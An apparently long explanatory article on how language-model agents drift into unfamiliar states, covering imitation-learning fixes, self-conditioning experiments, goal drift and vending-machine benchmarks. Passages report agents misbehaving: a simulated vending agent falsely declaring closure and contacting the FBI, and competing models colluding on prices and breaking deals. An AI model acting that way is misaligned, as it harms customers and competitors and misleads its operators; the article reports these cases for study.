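When the teacher took over, the code was the same as at the start. But the agent's state includes its whole history, which by turn 29 was mostly repeated file views. A teacher that finds faults sooner would rarely produce such a history. The model rereads its own reasoning and commands before each turn, so every word it writes changes its later inputs, even if it never edits a file. Even a student that makes no mistakes ends up with a different history from the teacher's if it tackles the problem in a different order.

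### How far a student drifts from its teacher

Lauffer and colleagues measured this drift in two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that other researchers had cloned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

1. They picked 10 tasks at random and collected 50 runs from each model.
2. At each turn of each run, they fed the history so far to a separate model that converts text into 4,096 numbers, called an *embedding*. Similar texts get similar numbers.
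3. They took groups of 10 histories from the same turn and fitted a normal distribution to each group's embeddings, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
4. They compared the student's distribution with the teacher's using the Fréchet distance, ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). The first term measures how far apart the averages are, and the second is zero when the two groups are spread out in the same way.

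The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. The two students gave similar curves. The distance between random subsets of the teacher's own runs stayed very low, so the growth isn't just due to all runs spreading out over time.

This is direct evidence that the student's state distribution departs from the teacher's, even after the student is cloned from that teacher. It is weaker evidence of harm. An early difference stays in the history for the rest of the run, so the distance could grow even if the student made no further errors. Late turns also come only from runs that are still going, which may be the ones going badly. Ten points are also very few for describing a distribution in 4,096 dimensions. Training experiments are needed to determine whether the drift does harm.

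### The student starts and the teacher finishes

DAgger is awkward to use for software-engineering agents. Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that it collects one action from the teacher in each state but never lets the teacher finish the task, so the teacher produces no patch that could be used to check its advice. DAgger also takes a lot of computation. A model that continues its own text can reuse most of its earlier computation, but a teacher that answers separate queries about another model's run has to repeat much of it, unless developers find a way to avoid this.

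Lauffer and colleagues therefore use a single handover, which they call an *on-policy expert correction*:

1. Pick a turn between 0 and 30 at random.
2. Let the student work on the task until that turn.
3. Give the run to the teacher, with the history rewritten in the teacher's usual format. The teacher receives no hint that another model wrote it.
4. Let the teacher finish, and keep the run only if the patch passes the tests.
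5. Train the student on the teacher's turns. A *mask* leaves the student's own turns in the input but removes them from the loss, so the student learns how to continue from them without learning to write them.

AggreVaTe used the same kind of handover to measure how much a mistake worsens the outcome. Here, the student instead learns to copy the teacher's actions. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply because the history comes from the student alone only up to the handover.

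A further filter removes runs in which an agent takes an identical action three times in a row or reads files 20 or more times in a row. Some tasks are so easy that an agent stuck in a loop still solves them eventually, so passing the tests doesn't rule out such runs. They do a lot of damage in training, because a long series of nearly identical actions has a large influence on the network. (The yamllint run seems to break the second rule, although Lauffer and colleagues say that it comes from their training data.)

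The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified tasks the 32-billion-parameter student solved after further training.

| Further training | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 2,000 teacher runs | 34.4 |
| 3,000 teacher runs | 36.0 |
| 961 handover runs and 961 teacher runs | 39.0 |
| 961 handover runs and 2,000 teacher runs | 40.0 |
| Handover runs without the mask | 31.8 |
| Handover runs without the filter | 36.4 |

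When handover runs replaced half the teacher's runs, with the total roughly unchanged, the student solved 23 more tasks out of 500. Removing the mask eliminated almost all of that gain. Training only on the student's own successful runs made the student much worse. The mask made no difference for a 7-billion-parameter student tested on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks. That student's score rose from 13.3% to 17% with the filter but fell to 11% without it.

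Differences in how researchers run the test can change a score by as much as the gain itself, so only comparisons within one set-up mean much. The developers of a 32-billion-parameter model cloned from about 5,000 teacher runs reported a score of 40.2%, equal to the best result in the table, but Lauffer and colleagues got 36.4% when they tested the same model.

It is also unclear whether the student learned to recover. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed runs. Among those that ended without a patch, loops accounted for 50% after cloning on 3,000 teacher runs and 54% after the best mixture. If the method worked mainly by teaching the student to escape from loops, the second figure should be lower. Later handovers, which leave the teacher more of the student's mistakes to deal with, helped only slightly. Handovers in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 led to scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and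 32.6%, a difference of eight tasks between the lowest and highest.

### On-policy distillation

Another approach lets the student do all the writing and uses the teacher only to grade it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed this method by treating the teacher as an expert on call, as in DAgger. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab describes a simple version in *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and the method grades each one:

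1. The student writes an answer, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher processes the same text in a single pass, which yields the probability it would have given to each of those tokens.
3. The score of a token is log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
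5. The improved student writes new text, and the cycle repeats.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.06, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3. If both gave it 0.6, the score is zero. The negative of the average score estimates the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities throughout the student's text.

Thinking Machines Lab compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Ordinary reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Cloning is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner will seldom reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades each of the beginner's own moves.

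The grades can show where an answer goes wrong. In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes remained in a hot frying pan and treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got no penalty, because it followed predictably from what the student had already written.

Thinking Machines Lab used the method to raise a student model's score on a mathematics competition from 60% to 70%, with an estimated 9 to 30 times less compute than further cloning would have taken. The estimate for cloning is an extrapolation, and mathematics problems, unlike software-engineering tasks, involve no files or commands.

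On-policy distillation requires a student that already writes reasonable answers, because grading can do little to improve the text that a very poor student writes. Agarwal and colleagues started from models that had already had ordinary supervised training. The method also requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Taking turns

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. A random draw before each turn decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the student trains on the teacher's answers in every state. Over five rounds of 512 tasks each, the teacher acts in all turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% from the third on.

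The method uses DAgger's main idea, but DAgger's guarantee does not apply to it. DAgger's theory requires the expert's share of turns to fade towards zero, and here it never falls below 60%. At that level, the student has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking ten turns in a row, so a stretch like the 29 turns in yamllint would practically never occur. Each round also updates the student on that round's data instead of retraining it on all the data so far.

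Li and colleagues trained student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, and tested the students on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that ran on their system.

| Training | 4-billion student (%) | 8-billion student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
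| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The low figures for reinforcement learning are weak evidence about that method, because it used only 293 training tasks while the others could draw on 2,338. Cloning was also at a disadvantage, because it used only the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, whereas the mixed method collected up to 2,560 runs and needed only a valid patch from each. When Li and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples, the smaller student reached 26% on a subset of 100 tasks with turn-by-turn mixing, while with cloning it peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. In the table, mixing beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller student, or about 18 tasks.

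Much of what the student learned from any teacher was to submit a patch at all. Before training, the smaller student submitted one in 52% of tasks. All four methods that used a teacher raised this to more than 97%, so they differ mainly in the quality of the patches. Among the failed patches, 20% had syntax or runtime errors when the student was trained by cloning, compared with 16% when it was trained by turn-by-turn mixing.

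Li and colleagues also measured the smaller student's error in the states it reached, by letting it attempt 100 tasks and calculating its average reverse KL divergence from the teacher. Under cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Under the mixed method, it stayed near 0.10 after the initial drop. At a divergence of 0.10, the teacher gives the student's tokens, on geometric average, about 90% of the probability the student gives them. At 0.126, the figure is about 88%.

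The Fréchet distance measured by Lauffer and colleagues compares the states that two models reach, while the divergence compares what the two models would write in the student's states. The divergence is closer to the loss averaged over d_π, which determines success in use. Its rise under cloning could mean that the student became worse specifically in the states its own actions lead to, or that it overfitted its 684 recordings and became worse everywhere. Measuring the divergence on fresh runs by the teacher would distinguish these explanations, since only overfitting should raise it there as well.

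### Who produces the states and who supplies the labels

Li and colleagues compare training methods by where the states come from, where the actions to learn come from, and how much weight each action gets. The table compares the methods above in the same way.

| Method | Who produces the states | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Teacher | Teacher's actions |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Its own actions, weighted by the final result |
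| On-policy distillation | Student | Its own tokens, graded by the teacher |
| Handover (Lauffer and colleagues) | Student, then teacher | Teacher's actions after the handover |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | Both, at random | Teacher's actions in every state |
| DAgger without expert help | Student | Teacher's actions in every state |

Of these methods, only cloning gives the student no influence on the states. On-policy distillation and DAgger can use exactly the same states, but on-policy distillation grades only what the student has written. If the student almost never writes a script to reproduce a fault, on-policy distillation has almost no chance to reward it for doing so. In DAgger, the teacher supplies its own action, so it can demonstrate the script straight away. For a related reason, Thinking Machines Lab recommends cloning first to introduce new behaviour, then on-policy distillation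 to refine it.

The handover method and turn-by-turn mixing also work when developers can see only the teacher's text. But both methods require developers to pay for the teacher to write whole actions, which costs more than having it grade existing text.

### Teachers in unfamiliar states

The histories a student produces can be unfamiliar to the teacher too, yet all these remedies assume that the teacher can respond to them well. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the student's text became less predictable to the teacher with every turn, and another hundred steps of training hardly changed this. The result is ambiguous, because a competent teacher should also assign low probability to a bad action. *ADWIN* (2026) gives clearer evidence from the teacher's own predictions. Later in a student's text, the teacher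 spreads its probability over more possible next tokens, which means it is less confident about what should follow. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found the same loss of confidence in long chains of reasoning, and they point out that it weakens the corrections the student receives. In the theory of noisy teachers by Sriraman and colleagues, the teacher errs at a fixed rate, but in these studies its reliability depends on how far the student has drifted.

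Li, Zheng and colleagues respond by having the teacher take some of the turns, as in turn-by-turn mixing, but they reduce its share from 100% to zero over the first 80% of training. On text-based household, science and shopping tasks, a student with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way completed 19.9% on average, compared with 16.1% after ordinary on-policy distillation. When the teacher's share stayed fixed at 25%, 50% or 75%, the student completed 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8%, respectively. Larger fixed shares did earn more partial credit, so the student apparently learned useful intermediate steps but not how to finish a task by itself. If software tasks work the same way, the 60% floor in the experiment by Li, Qiang and colleagues may have held their students back.

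Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, start from a more capable student that already solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Its teacher solved 67.2%. Their method, CARE-OPD, avoids running the student through whole tasks during training:

1. Before training, collect runs by the teacher alone and runs that a frozen copy of the student starts and the teacher finishes. Keep the ones that succeed.
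2. Have the teacher look back over each finished run and pick the turns that later events showed to be important.
3. During training, give the current student the history before one of these turns and let it write a new turn, which no one executes.
4. Grade that turn as in on-policy distillation, but discard the cases in each batch where the teacher was least confident.

Low confidence was more common near the handover from student to teacher, which fits the other evidence that teachers struggle with students' histories. CARE-OPD raised the student to 59.5%, averaged over three training runs. Cloning reached 54.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 56.3% when it graded all turns of a run and 57.7% when it graded one at random. CARE-OPD closed about 45% of the gap to the teacher, and cloning closed about 11%. CARE-OPD also took 45% less time than a version of on-policy distillation that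 kept running the student through tasks.

Two of the comparison methods come close to isolating the effect of the states. In both, the current student writes a single turn and the teacher grades it. ReOPD, which takes the preceding history from the teacher's runs, reached 53.9%, while the other method, which takes it from the student's own runs, reached 57.7%. ReOPD also favours early turns and uses stored runs instead of fresh ones, so the states may not explain the whole 3.8-point difference. Even so, comparing these two methods gives better evidence of the states' effect than a comparison with cloning, where the form of the feedback changes along with the states.

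These gains are a few points each, for students well below the best models of 2026. The studies did not test whether the gains persist when the student is nearly as good as the teacher, and a developer's strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. One alternative is to use specialised teachers. KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training separate experts for software engineering, tool use, web programming and other work, then combining them in one model by on-policy distillation on that model's own runs. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software tasks, the combined model ranked second to Claude Opus 4.8 among the models in the team's comparison.

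## Long-running language agents: models that read their own mistakes

A language-model agent's history is part of its state, so a mistake at step 10 may still be in its input at step 50. Developers can train a model on histories that contain mistakes, as in the software-engineering experiments, but any long run in use will still contain some errors. Even if these errors had no effect on later steps, long tasks would fail more often than short ones because each extra step is another chance to fail. To find out whether earlier errors make later ones more likely, researchers have to separate that effect from the effect of task length.

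### A constant error rate and a rising one

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It then completes T steps with probability p^T. With p = 0.99, this falls to one half at about 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 at about 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If s is the required success rate, setting p^T = s and taking logarithms gives

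T = ln s / ln p.

For s = ½ and p close to 1, this is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks a lot. An agent with p = 0.99 can manage only 10 steps if it has to succeed 90% of the time.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of the tasks an agent can complete, even though the gain looks trivial on a short test.

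This calculation assumes that the agent is as reliable at step 500 as at step 1, so its chance of failure grows no faster than the length of the task. Under self-induced shift, however, earlier errors raise the error rate. The table compares two hypothetical agents that err in 1% of steps until their first mistake. After that, one still errs in 1% of steps and the other errs in 5%.

| Steps | Chance of no mistakes (both agents) | Expected mistakes, constant rate | Expected mistakes, rising rate |
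|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 5 | 21 |

The two agents differ only after the first mistake, so they have the same chance of a perfect run, and a test that stops counting at that mistake can't distinguish between them.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues chose a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and report the new total, without writing out its reasoning first.

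All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the most reliable model in this test, were still free of mistakes. A constant success rate of about 95% per turn would produce the same decline. Earlier mistakes can't explain it, because the history contains no mistakes until the first one occurs.

A second measure does allow for such an effect. It asks whether the model added the right number to whatever total it had last reported, so an old mistake in the total doesn't count again at every later turn. This accuracy also fell as the runs went on. By then the history was longer, but it also contained more mistakes, and either could be the cause. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the history:

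1. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format.
2. They varied the share of these answers that were wrong, starting from zero.
3. They let the model continue, and compared its accuracy at the same turn, such as turn 100, across the different histories.

Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone somewhat reduces their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect at turn 100. But when the number of turns was the same, all of these models, including the largest, got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

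A likely reason is that language models learn to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct examples. The sequence-labelling program that copied its own wrong labels failed in a similar way, although it repeated a particular mistake, while these models become less accurate in general.

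Planting mistakes in a model's history shows how sensitive the model is to them, but not how often it would build up such a history by itself. Few working agents have a history in which half the answers are wrong. For more realistic evidence, Sinha and colleagues went through failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of them. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). These percentages are much weaker evidence than the experiment, since an agent may also repeat a useless search because it can't find a better one.

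### Reasoning first, or remembering less

Qwen3 models can also run in a "thinking" mode, where they write out their reasoning before answering. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer and not just a likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approach each turn more independently. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

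Despite being told to think step by step, ordinary models from the Gemma3 family made more mistakes when their history contained flawed reasoning that the researchers had generated. When the researchers removed the earlier reasoning and left only the answers, the models followed that format and soon stopped reasoning, even though they had been told to do so.

Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the longer answers filled the space available for the history, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

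Gemma3 12B kept a running sum going for longer when it was shown only the most recent turns, and it did better the fewer it was shown. Training for the driving model ChauffeurNet used a similar idea, hiding the car's past motion in half of the examples. But a running sum is an unusually easy case for shortening the history, because the model needs only the last total and the new word. An agent fixing a program, by contrast, has to remember which repairs it has already tried.

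The study's ranking of the leading models of 2025 is now out of date. GPT-5 came first, correctly summing as many as 2,176 numbers in a single turn at least 80% of the time. The planted-error experiment will probably stay useful for longer, because researchers can repeat it on any model whose history they can edit.

### From a missing delivery to the FBI

An agent that runs a business has to deal with the consequences of its actions as well as the record of them. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models manage a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered goods from suppliers by email, set prices, and instructed a second agent that stocked the machine and collected the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could save notes and look them up later.

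Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who played for five hours. In its most successful run, the model kept track of stock and daily sales and found that it sold more at weekends. Only three of its five runs increased the starting capital. Every model had runs that went off course, and those runs rarely recovered.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run covered about 18 simulated days and went wrong as follows:

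1. The agent believed that its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so its instructions to stock the machine produced errors.
2. It decided that the business would fail after ten days without sales. The actual rule was ten days in a row without paying the fee.
3. At message 190, it searched the web for a way to reach senior executives in an emergency. Three messages later, it emailed an "Executive Team" to warn of imminent collapse.
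4. At message 245, it announced that the business was closing.
5. It then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, which it couldn't understand, and tried to contact the FBI.

The run continued to message 1,076, with an automatic reminder to keep going whenever the agent didn't use a tool.

The first mistake was almost harmless. The simulation sends an email when goods arrive, so a competent manager taking over at that point could have waited for the email and then stocked the machine. In DAgger's terms, the recoverability u was small. The business was also in no danger, since none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs ended with a net worth below $476.

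The later errors depended increasingly on what the agent had written. None of its tools could close the business, so the closure existed only in its own messages, and the daily fee was puzzling only to a reader who believed them. This fits self-induced shift well, but it is a single run that Backlund and Petersson chose because it was striking. They did not restart it with the first mistake corrected, so nobody knows whether that would have kept the agent on course.

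### Drift from an assigned goal

An agent can also carry out each step competently but gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given. Arike and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, over histories of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents they tested tended to drift further from their goal when a long task required them to adapt and other messages pushed them towards a competing goal. This appeared to be partly because agents increasingly followed patterns in their history as it grew.

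In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading version of this test with newer models. The agent's instructions tell it to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urge it to buy shares in companies with low emissions. No share serves both goals. If the agent invests its whole budget, its drift score is the fraction of the money in the wrong shares.

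Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed little or no drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue for ten steps from a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even more money into the wrong shares. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the instructions said explicitly that the whole budget, including shares already held, had to serve the goal. Unclear instructions therefore explain some of the apparent drift.

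The newer models did not reach the states in the inherited portfolios on their own in this test, so the result shows that they recover poorly from such states, not that they tend to get into them. This matters most when one model takes over another's work. Menon and colleagues ran a similar test in a simulated emergency department and found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

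Another experiment used each model's own history. The model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The history contained no mistakes, since profit had been the right goal at the time. Some models therefore tend to continue what they have been doing, whether or not it was a mistake, like the driving networks that stayed stopped because they were already stopped.

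### Length, tools or past output

If models use long inputs badly, a long history could cause all these failures by itself. The running-sum experiment shows that this happens in smaller models, but also that mistakes do harm when the length is the same. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when an agent's 30,000-token window filled up and when its run failed. If length or forgetting were the main cause, we would expect a change at that point, because the input stops growing and the agent starts to lose its oldest messages. However, they ran each model only five times, which could hide a moderate effect.

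Poor tools are a more plausible explanation for agents that run real businesses. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Language-model agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and took customers' requests over a chat service. Andon Labs ran one of these trials, Project Vend, with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the agent could find suppliers and handle requests, but lost money in the first phase because mistakes and exploitable discounts compounded. Losses can add up this way even if no mistake makes the next one more likely. If customers learned that the agent gave in to requests for discounts, the agent had changed their behaviour, which is a different kind of shift.

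Results improved in the second phase, but the team had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and more agent roles at once, so it is unclear which change helped. Better tools may mainly prevent first mistakes. For example, a clear warning that a delivery is still on its way might have kept the simulated vending machine in business, even if the model remained just as likely to follow some other mistake with more mistakes.

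The running-sum task uses no tools, so tools can't explain its results. Dependence on past output is therefore the best-supported of the three explanations in the laboratory. For agents at work, the evidence comes mostly from reading their histories afterwards. A stronger test would save a run just after its first mistake, copy it many times, correct the mistaken message in half of the copies, and let them all continue. Both groups would start with the same state of the business and the same length of history, so any difference in later mistakes would come from that message.

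### Agents in 2026

Andon Labs' newer test, Vending-Bench 2, is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how each agent runs its business for a simulated year and has to cope with delays and dishonest suppliers. In the first version, agents used their tools less and less as the months went by. The best models now work at a steady rate through 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the new test.

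The latest results come from a version in which several agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models coordinated their prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. This misconduct differs in kind from the closure of 2025, because only a coherent agent could carry it out. Models also still earn far less than they could. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy in the version without competitors would earn roughly $63,000 in a year.

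The headline score is an average balance, which can hide bad runs, so it is harder to tell how often current models derail. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first although two of its five runs failed to make money. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run vending machines at several sites, similarly argues that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails, and also tracks how performance changes over time.

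METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, provides the best evidence of how much agents have improved. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent runs, which is usually several times shorter (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure and put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks by November 2026, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

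The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

If the p^T formula held and the number of steps grew in proportion to human time, going from 50 minutes to 27 hours would require an error rate about 32 times lower. An agent could also complete tasks ten times as long at the same error rate if it repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth up to 2025 mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, so both probably contributed.

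The pattern of failures doesn't fit the formula well either. METR's example is GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If independent slips at a constant rate caused the failures, nearly all tasks of similar length would have had mixed results. Failure seems to depend more on whether the agent can do a particular task at all than on its luck at each step.

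METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Hiding the history would not help an agent with such a task. To complete it, a model has to read a long record of its own failed attempts and still make progress.

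## What the cases share: why a fixed test set misses states the agent will reach

The eight cases differ in who produced the training states, whether the agent can recover from a mistake, whether its actions are continuous, and how long it runs. The table compares one example from each.

| Example | Who produced the training states | Way back after a mistake | Actions | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
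| ALVINN | Human driver, plus software that shifted the images | Steer back | Continuous | Up to half a mile |
| Super Tux Kart with DAgger | A person at first, then mostly the learner | The game returns the kart to the track | Continuous | About 1,000 decisions |
| Walker2d clone | Trained expert network | Regain balance, unless the figure falls | Continuous | Up to 500 steps |
| Robot arm | Mostly human demonstrators | Try again, unless something breaks | Continuous | One short task, sometimes repeated for hours |
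| Self-driving car | Human drivers | Steer or brake in time | Continuous | Minutes to hours |
| KataGo | KataGo, playing itself | Little chance after losing a large group | Discrete | A few hundred moves |
| Software-engineering agent | Stronger model | Undo the edit, though the history still contains it | Discrete | Tens of turns |
| Vending-machine agent | People, and models doing other tasks | Often easy for the business, harder for the history | Discrete | Thousands of messages |

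No single column predicts whether errors compound. The Walker2d clone and the learners in Simchowitz and colleagues' worst case all had continuous actions, but the clone's loss grew only in proportion to the length of the walk, while the learners' errors grew exponentially. KataGo trained on states from its own play and still lost to an opponent that led it into unfamiliar ones. The best guide is how easily the agent can recover from a mistake. An agent playing Pong loses little when it slips, but one at the edge of a cliff can lose the rest of the run.

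In all eight cases, a fixed test set misses states the agent will reach. An agent has more possible histories than any test can contain, and its own policy determines which of them occur. When tasks are long, reweighting old runs can't correct for the difference between the histories in the test and those the agent produces. Each of these claims has limits.

### Ten choices per turn

An agent with ten choices at each of 30 turns can produce 10^30 different histories, even if the environment always responds the same way. A computer that checked a million histories per second would need about 3 × 10^16 years to check them all.

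This count exaggerates the problem, because agents don't choose at random. If the agent takes its most likely option 90% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, its runs are about as varied as draws from 12 million equally likely histories. (This number is e raised to the power of the entropy, a standard measure of variety.) If it takes its most likely option 99% of the time, 74% of its runs are identical and the number drops to ten, which a test set could easily cover.

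The more serious problem is that a different agent tends to reach different states. Suppose developers save an old model's runs as a test, and a new model makes the same choice as the old one in 95% of turns. Only about 21% of the new model's runs will still match the old model's path after 30 turns, and 0.6% after 100. The saved runs are therefore off-policy data for the new model. Testing on them can make the new model look better than it is, or worse, because they may include confused situations that the new model would never get into.

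Saved runs of a deterministic policy are still enough to test an agent that rarely departs from them, because Foster and colleagues' bound on the loss depends on how often the agent departs, not on what it does afterwards. But a language model that writes its own reasoning departs from any saved run almost immediately, so the bound is useless for it.

### Reweighting old runs

Statisticians have a standard way to learn about one distribution from samples of another, called *importance weighting*. Suppose an old policy π₀ produced a log of runs, and developers want to know the average reward of a new policy π. They multiply the reward of each logged run by the weight

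w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π₀(a_T|s_T)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that π picks action a in state s. Runs that the new policy would produce more often therefore count for more. The environment responds to a given action with the same probabilities under both policies, so these cancel out and nobody needs to know them. The estimate is correct on average as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

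The weights vary too much. Suppose an old policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and a new one picks the first action 66% of the time. The weight for one step is either 0.66/0.5 = 1.32 or 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. Under the old policy, these weights have a mean of 1 and a mean square of about 1.1. If the steps are independent, the mean squares multiply, so after 100 steps the mean square is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, while the mean is still 1. A few runs then have enormous weights, and the rest have little effect. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs in a log divided by the mean square is the number of fresh runs the log is worth.

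| Steps | Mean square of the weight | Fresh runs that 100,000 logged runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 39,000 |
| 30 | 17 | 5,700 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 7 |
| 200 | 190 million | Less than 1 |

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, named this problem the *curse of horizon*. They weight single states instead of whole runs. The weight for a logged step is d_π(s)/d_π₀(s), the ratio of how often the new and old policies visit the state, times the ratio of their probabilities of taking the logged action. In their example, an agent walks around a ring. The old policy usually steps clockwise and the new one usually steps the other way. The variance of the weights for whole runs grows exponentially with the length of the walk. But both policies visit every place on the ring equally often, so the state ratio is 1 and only the ratio for one action remains, however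 long the walk. In most tasks the state ratio is unknown, so Liu, Tang and colleagues estimate it from the log by looking for weights where each state's weight matches the average weight of the steps that lead into it.

Weighting states instead of whole runs does not always reduce variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under mild conditions, the variance from weighting whole runs grows exponentially with the run length T. Weighting states can reduce this to the order of T² in some tasks. But the paper also gives a two-step task where weighting states has a variance of 0.32 and weighting whole runs has 0.23, even though the ratios for the states are known exactly.

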